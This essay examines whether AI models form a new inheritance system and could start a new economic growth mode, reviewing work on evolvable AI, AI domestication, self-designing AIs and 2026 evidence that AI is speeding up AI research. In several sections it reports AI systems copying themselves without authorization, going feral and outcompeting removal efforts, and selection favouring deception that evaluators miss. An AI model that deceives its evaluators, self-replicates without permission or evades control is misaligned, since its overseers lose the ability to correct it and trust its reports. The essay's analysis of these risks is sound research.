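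In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) treat digital information as a replicator, something that exists in many copies that can vary and compete. Computers copy files almost perfectly, people keep and share some files more than others, and programs can combine parts of different files. They estimate that the world stored about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014, roughly 500 times what it would take to record the genome of every living person. If storage kept growing by 38 percent a year, it would match the information in the DNA of all the cells on Earth in about 110 years.

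These totals count copies, so they do not measure how much distinct information there is. A video saved on a million phones counts a million times, as does a genome in a million cells of a tree. Digital files pass most of the five tests for a new inheritance system. They are copied independently of what anyone remembers, with unlimited heredity and very high fidelity, and modern societies depend on them. It is less clear that they are a distinct store, because a recipe in a text file has the same words as a recipe on paper, even though the medium is new.

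In Gillings and colleagues' account, digital information acts through AI somewhat as a gene acts through a protein. If AI did nothing more, it would resemble the genetic code, which changed how cells used information but was not by itself a new inheritance system. But a model's weights also store what it has learned, and computers can copy them, so the weights are the best candidate for a new inheritance system. The notes and skill files that AI agents leave for one another are a form of writing, which is not a new inheritance system.

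### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry returned to the subject in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They warn that AI systems may soon emerge whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires only copying, variation and selection, not DNA or living cells.

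Much depends on who does the selecting. In what Müller and colleagues call a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. Programmers have worked this way for decades. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of Müller and colleagues' examples, including AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

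In an "ecosystem" setting, nobody sets the goal, and the variants that are good at spreading become common. The biologist Tom Ray built a small ecosystem of this kind, called Tierra, more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved that used their neighbours to do part of the copying. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Müller and colleagues expect such selfish behaviour whenever an ecosystem combines multiplication, heredity, variation and selection. They do not think this behaviour requires great intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

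They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built through work, but fine-tuning can store what a model has learned in weights that its copies inherit. A language model might also identify an ability it lacks and add existing code that provides it. Bacteria similarly take up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, though they cannot plan it.

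Both features distinguish AI from genetic inheritance, but culture has them too. An apprentice can learn a trick that his master discovered last week, and a violin maker can lengthen an f-hole on purpose. Compared with culture, AI is new mainly because a computer can copy everything one model has learned without any teaching, which no expert can do for a pupil.

Müller and colleagues see early signs of a major transition. AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merging are changing how models inherit, and teams of agents are beginning to work as larger units. But The Brighter Side of News reports that they also name two thresholds AI has not crossed. AI does not maintain itself, because people supply what it needs to run, and deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) objects that such trends also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary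 evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. The objection is reasonable, and Szathmáry himself wrote in 2015 that biologists can recognize a major transition only afterwards.

An inheritance system is a smaller change than a major transition and may not need to cross either threshold. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. That may be true of a takeover, but inheritance doesn't require it. Modern maize can't scatter its own seed and depends on farmers to reproduce, yet it passes on its traits through DNA just as wild grasses do. Model weights can likewise carry inherited information even though people operate the computers that copy them.

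### Whether AI is domesticated

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection need not make AI dangerous. They compare AI systems to domestic animals. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it, and that the people who choose between AI systems can select for docility and obedience. They agree that AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

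In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues consider a step towards an ecosystem. The program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Agents that do well can become parents of further versions. Boudry points out that people chose the problems and so still determine what counts as success. He is right, but the machine still has inheritance, since each new agent starts from the code of an earlier one.

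Some of the dispute concerns definitions. Müller and colleagues argue that when many users and companies can copy and alter published models, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of people making separate choices. Both sides accept that control is dispersed but disagree about whether dispersed human choices count as breeding. Calling AI "domesticated" does not settle this, because the definition of domestication is also disputed. Human Progress defines it as human control over reproduction and concludes that house cats are only partly domesticated. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, say that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic populations from others.

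The more important disagreement is over whether selecting AI for ability makes it harder to control. Müller and colleagues note that farmers bred animals for traits that did not help them escape, such as the taste of their milk. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people or evade their controls. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs are weak evidence, however, because they only choose moves in a game. An agent that can write software and use the internet has many more ways to get around a restriction.

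They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text mainly because they learned from human writing and continue whatever story they are given. Companies retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's chances of having successors. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) answers that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. It adds that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. For example, if a dangerous failure happened once in a million uses, 100,000 independent tests would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but it would happen about a thousand times in a billion uses.

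The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this copying to evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem. Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it deliberately. Both sides agree that imperfect attempts to remove feral AI would favour the variants best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues think the possible harm is so great that governments should act before anyone knows who is right.

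Boudry and his critics disagree about how selection will shape AI, but both sides assume that models can inherit. Their debate therefore has less bearing on inheritance than its vocabulary suggests. A different kind of selection need not change the channel of inheritance. For example, people chose the sheepdog's ancestors, but sheepdogs inherit through the same channel as wolves.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would replace the general question with an assessment of five properties:

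- whether the system can replicate or start new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist in a form that successors can inherit
- whether it has ways to vary them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- what selects between variants, for example test scores, sales or the ability to evade detection
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

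Persistence and variation are directly relevant to whether there is an inheritance system, while the other properties are more relevant to how dangerous it might be. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models. Such records would help show how much of what an early model learned survives in its descendants, which can't be determined from the labels on Hugging Face.

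### When AI systems design their successors

Biological theories of evolution usually assume that mutations are small and random. An AI that designs its own successor could change almost everything about the design in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) works out how this affects evolution when people still decide which systems receive computing power.

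Let y_n(t) be the abundance of program n in generation t, and let its fitness, f_n, be the computing power that people give to its descendants. Let Q_mn be the probability that program n designs program m. The next generation is then

y_m(t + 1) = Σ_n Q_mn f_n y_n(t)

The sum includes the contribution of every program that might design m. Standard models of mutation and selection have the same form, but in those models a mutation can reverse an earlier one. In Harris's model no lineage returns to an earlier design, so the programs form an endlessly branching tree. People control f, but the programs determine Q.

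The Price equation again separates selection from changes made during transmission. If f̄ is the average fitness, it becomes

Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + the average change that design makes

The average in the last term gives more weight to programs with more descendants. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and the other half a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection raises the average by 0.5. If every program designs successors with one point more fitness than itself, design raises it by another 1. If the successors are one point less fit, the average falls by 0.5 despite selection.

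Selection can never lower average fitness, but design can, so later systems will not necessarily be better. In Harris's simplest example, each program in a single chain designs exactly one successor. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can fall to zero.

A program's immediate success is also a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After ten, A's lineage still has a size of 3, while B's has grown to 2^9, or 512, which is more than 99 percent of the total. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. In this setting, selection favours programs that produce good designers of further programs.

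Harris needs two further assumptions to guarantee that fitness approaches the highest value any reachable program could have. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every system must have at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, one whose descendants are all just like it. The second assumption amounts to requiring faithful inheritance, without which a lineage could find an excellent design and then replace it with something worse. Developers today can easily meet this requirement by keeping the old weights and running them again.

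Locking does not ensure that the winners are good for people. Harris shows that if genuine ability and deception both add to fitness, selection increases both. Deception could add to fitness by making a system seem more capable than it is to the people judging it. This complicates Boudry's point that companies retrain models they find to be deceptive, since deception that evaluators miss still adds to fitness. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment.

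The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its systems cannot change how they design successors in response to what people or other systems do. Even so, it shows that human control over selection does not amount to control over evolution, because AI systems, unlike the wheat that farmers select, design their own successors.

### Models as a cultural technology

The main alternative is that AI extends an inheritance system people already have. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025), in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, argue that people should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as technologies like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model condenses an enormous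 amount of human writing into something people can question.

How language models are trained supports this view. Most of the information in a language model originally came from human writing, and models trained only on one another's text lose rare words and facts. If people stopped making discoveries, models trained on text would have much less new material to learn from. On this view, a person talking to a chatbot is learning indirectly from other people, and the chatbot is more like a library than a new kind of learner.

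But a channel can be new even if its content comes from older ones. Early speakers no doubt talked about much that they had first learned by watching, and scribes wrote down what people already said aloud, yet speech and writing were both new channels. The second of the five tests depends on whether the new store copies independently, not on where its information came from.

Model weights pass this test. Copying a fine-tuned model passes on every change that the fine-tuning made, even if nobody can put those changes into words. In the subliminal learning example, a person gave one model an ordinary preference for owls, and the preference reached a second model through lists of numbers, a route that human culture does not have.

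The claim about content may also become less true. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine write new code, test it and build on whatever works, so they can pass on improvements that no person supplied. People still choose the tests, but a rule discovered by trial and error is still new information.

Farrell and colleagues' comparisons also support different conclusions. Printing made copying much cheaper but added no new inheritance system, because a printed Bible stores the same text as a handwritten one. The case for writing is much stronger, since it moved information out of the brain. If AI is a cultural technology as writing is, it can also be a new inheritance system. The two sides could agree on how models work and still disagree about whether a new inheritance system has to serve someone other than people.

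### Whether humans and AI could become one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence on each other could turn humans and AI into an integrated unit on which selection acts as a whole. Such a unit would have to produce offspring that resemble it.

People and computers cannot currently reproduce together, but Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks outside arrangements could do this for them, and illustrates the idea with bacteria. Two researchers placed mixtures of red and green cells of the same species in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of the communities and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every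 community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours survived. The researchers' procedure gave each mixture offspring, so selection could act on the mixtures even though the cells had not evolved a way to reproduce as a pair.

Rainey suggests that a society could give each child an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Children would then inherit both genes and AI. If some combinations of the two led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the combination, and people and devices could become increasingly dependent on each other.

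The arrangement would work slowly, though. At 25 years per generation, 35 rounds of selection would take 875 years. Developers replace AI systems so often that the inherited part would probably change beyond recognition before selection among families had much effect. Unless a society kept the copied part stable for centuries, the pairs would not resemble their parents closely enough for selection to work.

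In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey considers AI as something that arose within the human lineage. Most known transitions in individuality joined organisms that had lived separately, but a lineage can also produce new components itself. A duplicated gene normally remains part of the organism, but certain cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish have become independent lineages that spread from one animal to another. Rainey calls a transition autogenic if a component that arose within a lineage becomes part of a new unit that reproduces as a whole.

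Rainey describes three ways AI might become involved in such a change. Large AI systems could persist without reproducing and alter the conditions under which people live and have children. AI systems could instead form independent lineages that enter partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with another cell. Or children could inherit AI from their parents under a stable rule, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

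Rainey places today's language models in the first group because companies update them and the models do not reproduce independently. That description fits a chatbot that one company keeps improving better than it fits published models, some of which developers have copied and altered for dozens of generations. This copying counts as reproduction if a lineage may rely on someone else to copy it, as a looser definition of computer evolution allows, but not if the lineage must copy itself, as a strict definition requires.

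Companies might become composite individuals sooner than families, because businesses can multiply much faster. Rainey imagines a business that stores its routines, training methods and decisions in an AI system. Its owners could copy the system to a new place, hire new people and produce a second business much like the first. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that were best at founding similar businesses. Restaurant chains already do some of this with manuals and training courses, but a copied AI system could pass on more of what experienced managers know.

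In such a unit, humans might not be in charge. Mitochondria lost most of their genes and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar role even though they created AI.

Nobody has shown that any human–AI pair reproduces as a unit today, and Rainey does not say that one does. This does not affect whether AI is a new inheritance system, because new individuals and new types of hereditary information can arise separately. The eukaryotic cell was a new individual without a new type of hereditary information, while spoken language was a new type of hereditary information that did not create a new individual. Model weights could likewise become an important inheritance system while people and AI remained entirely separate individuals.

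### Verdicts on the five tests

AI is clearly separate from genetic inheritance, so the useful comparison is with human culture, including writing. The table gives verdicts for current AI models and for possible future systems that could make their own successors and obtain what they need to run.

| Test | AI models today | AI that maintains and reproduces itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distinct store | Pass for weights, with some doubt; fail for notes and skill files | Same |
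| 2. Independent copying | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Unlimited heredity | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Sufficient fidelity | Pass where developers copy weights; less certain where they retrain | Depends on how much each system redesigns its successors |
| 5. Later dependence | Not yet | Pass for the AI lineage; uncertain for people |

AI may not pass the first test, because model weights sit on the same disks as ordinary text. Weights are nothing new if stores are classified by medium, but they are quite different from text in the form of their information. A person can read a page of text but can't learn a fact by reading billions of weights. Speech raises the same difficulty, and anyone who accepts it as distinct from imitation has little reason to reject weights.

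Unlimited heredity is easy to establish. Harris calculates that one terabyte of memory could hold any of about 10^2,400,000,000,000 different programs. Nearly all of them would crash or do nothing, but the small fraction that worked would still far outnumber the computers that could ever run them.

The case for calling current AI a new inheritance system is weakest on fidelity. Improvements can build up within a family of fine-tuned models, but a model trained from random weights inherits much of what it gets from its predecessors through writing. Some of the progress between major models is therefore ordinary cultural inheritance, carried out by engineers who read one another's work.

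Future systems that reproduced themselves would not necessarily be better at inheritance. A program that copied itself exactly would have perfect fidelity, but one that redesigned its successors from scratch might pass on hardly anything, even if the new designs were clever. Systems could therefore become more independent of people while passing on less. Harris's locked copies would prevent this, as would keeping whatever worked.

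Dependence is the criterion that AI most clearly fails today. If every copy of every model's weights disappeared tomorrow, companies would lose expensive products, but developers could train new models from the text, code and methods they still had. That could change if people stopped practising skills that only models retained, or if developers could no longer produce good training data without an older model. A self-reproducing AI lineage would depend on its weights from the start, because its successors would inherit them. People would not necessarily depend on that lineage. Similarly, wild grasses have always depended on DNA, but people came to depend on a few of them only after they began to farm.

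## Whether AI's channels would start a new growth mode

Writing meets most of the criteria for a new inheritance system but did not start a growth mode, and the same could be true of AI. A better channel speeds up growth only if the old one was limiting it. AI's effect therefore depends on how much the slow spread and loss of knowledge now limit growth.

### Pope's argument

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks culture made such a difference because it ended an enormous waste, and that AI development has no comparable waste to end. He was answering theorists who expect AI to become far more capable very suddenly, in a "sharp left turn", because humans did. His argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) has five steps:

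1. An animal learns all its life, but almost all of that learning disappears when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes them slightly each time.
2. Learning is much faster than selection. At two updates a second, which Pope considers a low figure, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Selection acts on the genes once in that time.
3. Culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes.
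4. The acceleration came from getting around this one bottleneck. Human brains had been improving smoothly and did not suddenly become better at learning.
5. AI developers do not work in the wasteful way that evolution did. They don't train millions of small models, delete them all and keep only a slight adjustment to the design. They spend most of their computing power on one large model.

Developers often start a new model from random weights and so discard what the old one learned, which may seem to cast doubt on the last step. Pope replies that there is little to recover, because each leading model takes several times as much computing power to train as the one before. If the factor is 10, all the earlier models in the series together took only 11 percent as much computing power as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + …). If it is 4, they took a third as much. Reusing everything they learned would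 help, but by far less than 100,000-fold.

The figure of 100,000 is also much larger than the roughly 120-fold increase in growth that Hanson attributes to culture. The two figures measure different things, because most of what people learn does not help them feed more children. In Luttmer's model, growth rises with the square root of the speed of copying, so a 100,000-fold increase in speed would raise growth by a factor of about 316. If a similar relationship holds in general, a channel has to improve enormously to produce a new growth mode.

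Pope describes two ways AI could progress rapidly. AI systems could contribute to AI research, in which case progress would accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also gather useful training data themselves, for example by running biological experiments in quick succession. Both resemble culture in that one generation's output becomes the next one's training data. But he expects a smaller relative jump from either than from culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

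### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes the first step. Many animals pass on information that is not in their genes. Parents teach their young, mothers affect offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do so. Kulveit thinks this gives monkeys a large capacity for imitation. He argues that if passing on more learning had been so valuable, other species should have evolved to do it long before humans existed, yet none advanced as humans did.

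Pope answered that the animal channels already pass on about as much as they can. A full channel gives every generation the same head start over what its genes alone would provide, which raises the level of ability but not the rate of improvement. Human culture can carry more and more, so learning adds to the rate of improvement.

Kulveit doubts that animals use their channels to full capacity. The same telephone wire carries far more data with a modem at each end than as an ordinary voice line, and language may have been a similar upgrade. People have taught sign language to apes, so ape brains evidently had some spare capacity. To show how sudden such a change could be, Kulveit imagines a world in which a person who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises reproductive success by 50 percent. Any ape could transmit 128 bits, but finding the right ones would be difficult.

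Archaeology can't easily settle this. Stone tools hardly changed for 800,000 years, which we would expect if the toolmakers' channel was full, but also if it had plenty of room and nobody had found the right thing to put in it. Pope later defended a weaker claim, that a large waste was necessary for the human takeoff but perhaps not sufficient. Kulveit finds that version more plausible but less informative about AI.

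For AI, the important question is whether the last step is right, which researchers can study without knowing what happened to early humans. In Kulveit's counterexample, a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, where the model no longer has that information. A deployed model loses nearly everything it picks up in use, much as an animal does when it dies. Pope's calculation about reusing old training runs does not account for this loss.

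Nobody has measured how much useful knowledge is lost this way. Much of what people tell a chatbot matters only to them, and agents can already save some of the rest in files. But a fix that one coding agent finds may be useful to thousands of others. If the loss is large, AI has the kind of bottleneck Pope thinks it lacks, and removing it could speed up progress considerably.

### Copying a whole mind

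A related argument is that culture only partly removed the original bottleneck, because language is a narrow channel. When a great engineer dies, much of their skill and intuition is lost because it was never put into words. A computer can transmit everything a large model has learned in minutes, while a person would have to talk for centuries to convey as much data. On this view, people communicate just well enough for technology to accumulate at all, and copying or merging whole minds could remove much more of the bottleneck.

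The usual reply is that people have already put much of their most important knowledge into books, machines and institutions. It is hard to say how much remains unwritten, but the violin makers and the early printers show that some crafts depended heavily on unwritten knowledge. Copying is also limited because a copy has only the knowledge of the original. It saves years of training, but new knowledge still has to be discovered.

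Copying a mind also creates another worker, which is why Hanson has doubts about his own forecast. *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by ems, computer emulations of particular human brains, that doubles every few weeks or months. It grows this fast mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. Hanson still considers this plausible, but in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he worries that it would depart from the historical pattern, since he attributes all four earlier jumps to better ways of spreading innovations.

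A rough calculation shows how fast copied workers alone could make an economy grow. A rich economy has buildings, machines and other capital worth about three years of its output. If workers were no longer scarce, output could grow in proportion to capital. An economy that invested half its output would then add a sixth to its capital each year and double about every four years, ignoring wear and tear. To double every three months at the same rate of investment, it would have to produce its output with capital worth only about two months of that output. Its factories would have to be far more productive than today's, and somebody would have to discover how to build them.

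If ems or AI workers started a new growth mode, the proposal about inheritance channels would be right that a new channel marks the start of the mode, because copying a trained mind is a form of inheritance. But it would be wrong about the source of the growth if, as might happen, the growth came mostly from the number of workers and very little from the spread of knowledge.

### AI research in 2026

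AI research is the most likely place for an early effect, because researchers there use AI to build AI. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

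The estimate is based largely on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

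An improved index could reflect a single jump or a lasting increase in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone fit either reading, since the pace could have been unchanged apart from one step up when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump, because they continue the faster trend. A year of faster progress is still a short record compared with growth modes, which have lasted seven or more doublings.

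METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this figure. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

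#### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its design uses that compute. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace. Efficiency must then improve three times as fast to double total progress (1 + 3 = 4, instead of 1 + 1 = 2). Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times.

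Finding those improvements takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power doesn't change, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast to make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she suggests researchers today may need to work about 10 times as fast. Staff at Anthropic informally put the figure at around 12.

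Cotra thinks the acceleration could feed on itself, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her arithmetic also shows that a doubling falls far short of the kind of change Hanson describes. For AI progress to become 60 times as fast under the same assumptions, efficiency would have to improve 119 times as fast and researchers would have to work about 14,000 times as fast. More computing power or a way of doing research with fewer experiments would lower these figures.

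Her model leaves the budget for experiments unchanged, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers unrealistic. A company whose researchers can suddenly test ten times as many ideas has every reason to buy them more computers. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If only labour rises tenfold, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If research compute also rises tenfold, progress becomes 10 times as fast, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because companies can buy computers for experiments without using them to train their largest models. But the argument is based on what Anthropic had an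 incentive to do, and figures for what it actually bought would strengthen it.

#### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave differing accounts of its progress within two months. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. The company attributed the new model's unusually good results to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here means AI systems help scientists design, train and debug newer ones.

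Both statements could be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a large share of the work while only keeping progress at its usual pace. AI may also have helped the laboratory release models more often without improving them faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* draws straight lines between record-setting models so that more frequent releases alone don't look like faster progress. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress because it was written to assess that rate, and an interview is a poor place to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

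### Transmission, computing power or discovery

Pope's argument, Hanson's record and the proposal about channels all concern the transmission of information. An acceleration from more computers or faster discovery would be just as real, but it would not support the claim that a new inheritance channel caused it.

Most of the reported gains at Anthropic seem to come from discovery. AI writes code and runs experiments, and the improvements it helps to find go into the next model. Transmission plays a part, because later models can use the code and notes of earlier ones, but this is ordinary writing done by an AI. Copying weights matters in another way, by letting a company run many copies of its best model at once, which adds labour.

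Some of what people call discovery may be transmission. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in AI software may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If an older model selects or rewrites the text that a newer one learns from, as in the experiments with rephrased web pages, the improved data more effectively passes information from the older model to the newer one. But if companies improve their data by paying experts to write new material, the gain comes from human culture.

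In science outside AI, a further difficulty is that faster thinking does not by itself speed up experiments. Suppose half of a project's time goes to reading, thinking and writing, and half to laboratory work. If AI makes the first half 60 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the project finishes only about twice as fast. For the whole project to go 60 times as fast, the steps AI doesn't speed up must have taken less than a sixtieth of the original time. A drug trial that must follow patients for two years would not meet that condition, however quickly researchers shared what they knew.

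The table gives the most likely sources of each gain.

| Gain | Better transmission | More computing power | Faster discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at Anthropic | Some, through saved code and notes | Not training compute; perhaps much of the rest | Probably the largest part |
| Better training data | Yes, where older models select or rewrite it | Some, to run those models | Yes, where people or AI produce new knowledge |
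| Gemini 4 Argon's good results | Unknown | Yes, by the company's account | Some automation, but no measured acceleration |

Nobody outside Anthropic can say with confidence how much each of these causes contributed to its acceleration, partly because of the redactions. But the evidence is good enough to reject the simplest explanation, that AI progress sped up because models can copy one another's weights, since computers could copy weights exactly long before October 2025.

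### World output and a sixtyfold increase

World output shows no sign of a new growth mode so far. The International Monetary Fund estimates that it grew a little over 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, slower than Hanson's industrial mode. American output per hour of work grew roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, close to its average since the Second World War. A year of fast progress in AI laboratories would hardly show in these figures yet, so they are weak evidence about what will happen next.

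The smallest past jump Hanson identifies, a factor of 60, would shorten a doubling time of 15 years to three months. Output would then double four times a year and so grow 16-fold, an annual growth rate of 1,500 percent. That rate would be much more than 60 times the old one because each doubling builds on the last.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Speed relative to the industrial mode |
|---|---|---|
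| 21 years (recent world growth) | 3.3% | 0.7 |
| 15 years (industrial mode) | 4.7% | 1 |
| 2.6 years | 30% | 6 |
| 3 months | 1,500% | 60 |
| 22 days | About 10 million percent | 250 |

Growth of 30 percent a year would be unlike anything a large economy has sustained, but only a tenth of the way to a sixtyfold speed-up. If the starting point is the world's recent growth of 3.3 percent a year, a sixtyfold speed-up gives a smaller figure, about 600 percent a year.

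Part of the economy is already growing at nearly the required pace. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, which is a doubling every four months.

The apparent acceleration in revenue may come from faster-growing companies making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If a large company with revenue of 9 grows 3.5-fold every year and a small one with revenue of 1 grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Hanson's growth modes take over in the same way, with a new mode starting small and growing faster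 than the old one until it dominates the total.

But fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down as they become a larger part of the economy. AI companies earn their revenue from customers in other sectors, so that revenue can't keep growing eightfold a year unless those customers become richer or spend less on other things. A sector that began at a thousandth of world output and grew at this rate would be as large as today's world economy in a little over three years. AI's revenue growth is worth watching, but it is weak evidence that the rest of the economy will also grow quickly.

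### Early signs of a new mode

For years, a one-time rise in output can look like the start of a new growth mode. Suppose AI gradually makes the whole economy 50 percent more productive over a decade. If growth would otherwise have been 3.3 percent a year, it rises to about 7.6 percent for that decade and then returns to 3.3 percent. The first years of a true change of mode could have the same growth figures.

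Waiting for clearer figures could leave very little time. If a sector with a three-month doubling time makes up a thousandth of the economy, it adds only about 1.5 percentage points to growth over the next year, which might be mistaken for an ordinary good year. Two and a half years from the start, the sector is as large as the whole original economy. Looking at what drives the growth is therefore more useful.

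One sign of a new growth mode would be a growing lead from inheritance. Researchers could give two series of AI agents the same computing power and tasks, but let the agents in only one series keep their predecessors' weights, notes and tools. If the inheriting series' lead kept widening over many generations, the channel would have raised the rate of improvement, as Pope thinks culture did for humans, whereas a constant lead would mean a one-time gain in ability. The same method could test Kulveit's point about chat windows, by measuring how much of what one agent learns improves the others within a few days. The tasks would need to be open-ended, because a lead can't keep growing once both series get perfect scores.

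Another sign would be that the AI sector takes less and less time to reproduce its equipment. An economy can't double every three months if it needs years to build a chip factory or a power station. Physical measurements, such as how long a new factory takes to make as many machines as it contains, are harder to misread than revenue, which can rise because of higher prices or excited investors. If the number of AI systems soared while construction times stayed the same, growth would probably slow when electricity and chips ran short.

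A new growth mode would also require the time from a promising idea to a tested product in wide use to fall across many industries, including medicine, farming and construction. If AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the backlog of untested ideas will grow. But laboratories can automate experiments too, so the backlog could shrink even while the number of hypotheses keeps rising. That would be a better sign of a new mode than any further increase in the number of ideas.

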